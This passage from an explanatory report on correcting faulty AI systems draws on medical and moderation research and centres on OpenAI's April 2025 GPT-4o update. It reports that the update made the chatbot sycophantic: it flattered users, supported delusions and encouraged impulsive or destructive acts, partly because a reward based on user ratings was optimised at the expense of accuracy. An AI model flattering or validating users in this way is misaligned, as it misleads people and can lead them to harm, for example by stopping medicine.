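Results can also change in the other direction. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* covers 27 results that laboratories upgraded from uncertain to harmful or probably harmful. Twelve patients then had more intensive screening or preventive surgery. Eight did not need the correction because they had already taken the appropriate steps for other reasons, and two had died before it was made. The researchers had too little information to judge the other five cases.

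### How OpenAI withdrew a faulty update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update had looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy either. The company released the update because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease.

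Part of the cause was that the update added a reward in training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a company that trains on their ratings can make its model worse while its satisfaction figures improve. Professional reviewers can also be biased, and a company should check their judgements before training on them.

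OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Over the next two days, it monitored early use and user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

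The first partial repair came about three days after the release of the GPT‑4o update began, and the full repair after about five. That is fast compared with a monthly review, but 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a million of them came to serious harm in a week because of the update, that would be 500 people a week, or about 70 for each extra day.

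The company learned of the fault mainly from usage patterns and complaints. A reviewer reading one conversation at a time might well have missed it, because a single flattering reply can look like ordinary politeness. She would have been more likely to notice it if she had compared how the old and new versions replied to the same messages.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when other measurements look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. Unlike restoring the old model, these changes could prevent different faults in future updates.

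OpenAI repaired the system within days, but in its account it doesn't mention any attempt to find or contact users whom the update had encouraged to do something dangerous. Someone who had stopped taking a medicine on Saturday with the chatbot's approval would have got a more sensible answer on Tuesday, but only if they raised the subject again.

### Repairs that cause new faults

OpenAI meant the sycophantic update to be an improvement. It combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. A company that tests each repair separately can miss problems that arise only when the repairs are combined.

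Suppose a service instructs its chatbot never to discuss painkillers with anyone who takes a blood thinner. The wrong answer about ibuprofen disappears, but some users may now choose aspirin without asking anyone, and aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding. Restoring an old version is usually safer than writing a new instruction because the company knows more about how the old version behaves. But the old version's faults also return, and users lose whatever the update had improved. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o gradually to avoid causing new problems.

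A correction can also cause problems in other computer systems. *Impact of Updating Pharmacogenetic Results* describes how staff at a US health center corrected stored genetic results that help doctors choose medicines. They planned to contact the affected clinicians directly and suppress automatic messages. Despite their planning and tests, forgotten links between the systems triggered notices to patients that new results were available. During the first wave of COVID-19, worried patients contacted their doctors, who contacted the laboratory.

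After a repair, a service should ask the chatbot the original question again in many different wordings. If none of 300 versions produces the error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the remaining error rate for such questions. This test can't reveal a new fault on another subject, so the service also needs to check a fresh random sample of answers from the repaired system.

Repairing a system can also reveal who else needs help. In *Challenges in returning results in a genomic medicine implementation study*, a laboratory updated its analysis software and found harmful variants that it had missed. The researchers had to send new reports to four people who had received reassuring ones, in some cases more than 600 days earlier. Two of the four didn't respond, although their medical records already mentioned the variant. An AI service can likewise run old questions through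 the repaired system and contact users whose answers would change in an important way.

### How people respond to late feedback

Clinicians often learn from reviews of their past work. In *audit and feedback*, someone measures what a clinician has done, compares it with a standard and tells the clinician the result. The 2026 edition of *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, includes 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors.

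Feedback usually helped a little. Across 177 of the studies, the median improvement in the share of cases where clinicians did what they should was 2.7 percentage points. The average was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) in a combined analysis that gave more weight to larger studies. Results varied widely, and more than half of the groups that received feedback also received education, so the improvement can't all be attributed to feedback.

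Feedback worked better when it concerned a person's own practice, compared that person with top performers, came from a respected colleague and included a plan for improvement. But repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. That comparison was between different studies, so it doesn't prove that repetition caused the smaller effects. Researchers may have repeated feedback most often where the behavior was hardest to change.

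Removing a post can also change how its author behaves. Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum where volunteer moderators removed 22,788 comments in just over three years. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment. The researchers used this delay to study people who commented both before and after the removal, comparing the change in their behavior with the change over the same period in similar users whose own removal was still to come.

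People were less likely to break the rules in their first comment after a removal. The team found no evidence that removal made them swear less, argue more persuasively or participate more in the forum. Some people left after a removal, and the analysis covers only those who stayed. So late removal can improve behavior, but the study shows this only for the next comment.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a much larger study covering 412 million Facebook comments, found a longer-lasting effect from immediate removal. Facebook's software scored each comment for violence and incitement, hid those above one threshold and deleted those above a higher one. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly alike, so comparing what the commenters did next is almost as good as a randomised experiment.

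Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. The drop was 0.12 per person in the following week, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. The effect was still present after 28 days, by which time people were commenting about as much as before. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other users. Hiding a comment had no significant effect. Facebook also warned people whose comments it deleted, so the warning may have mattered as much as the deletion.

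### A model has to be updated

Clinicians and commenters can change their behavior when told about a mistake, whereas a deployed language model generally doesn't change when a reviewer marks its answer as wrong. Some chatbots can store a correction for one user, but everyone else will get the same faulty answer until somebody retrains the model, edits its instructions or corrects the information it draws on. A company therefore can't use the Cochrane and social media findings to estimate how much its reviewers will improve its AI.

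If somebody does repair the AI system, the repair can protect far more people than feedback to clinicians. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each see ten patients a month with whom they could make a particular mistake, and they make it in 20% of cases, or 2,000 times a month. If feedback improves their practice by 6.2 percentage points, about 1,380 mistakes remain. A single AI system that made the same 2,000 mistakes with the same 10,000 patients might make almost none after one good repair. But a bad repair could affect all 10,000 patients, while a clinician who misunderstands her feedback can harm only her own patients.

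The delay between finding a fault and fixing it therefore matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a fault that affects ten people a day reaches an average of 33 people before reviewers catch it. If developers then need four weeks to release a repair, the fault reaches another 280. Doubling coverage would spare about 17 people, while halving the repair time would spare 140. If developers can't work faster, they can put a partial fix in place while they prepare a better one, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night.
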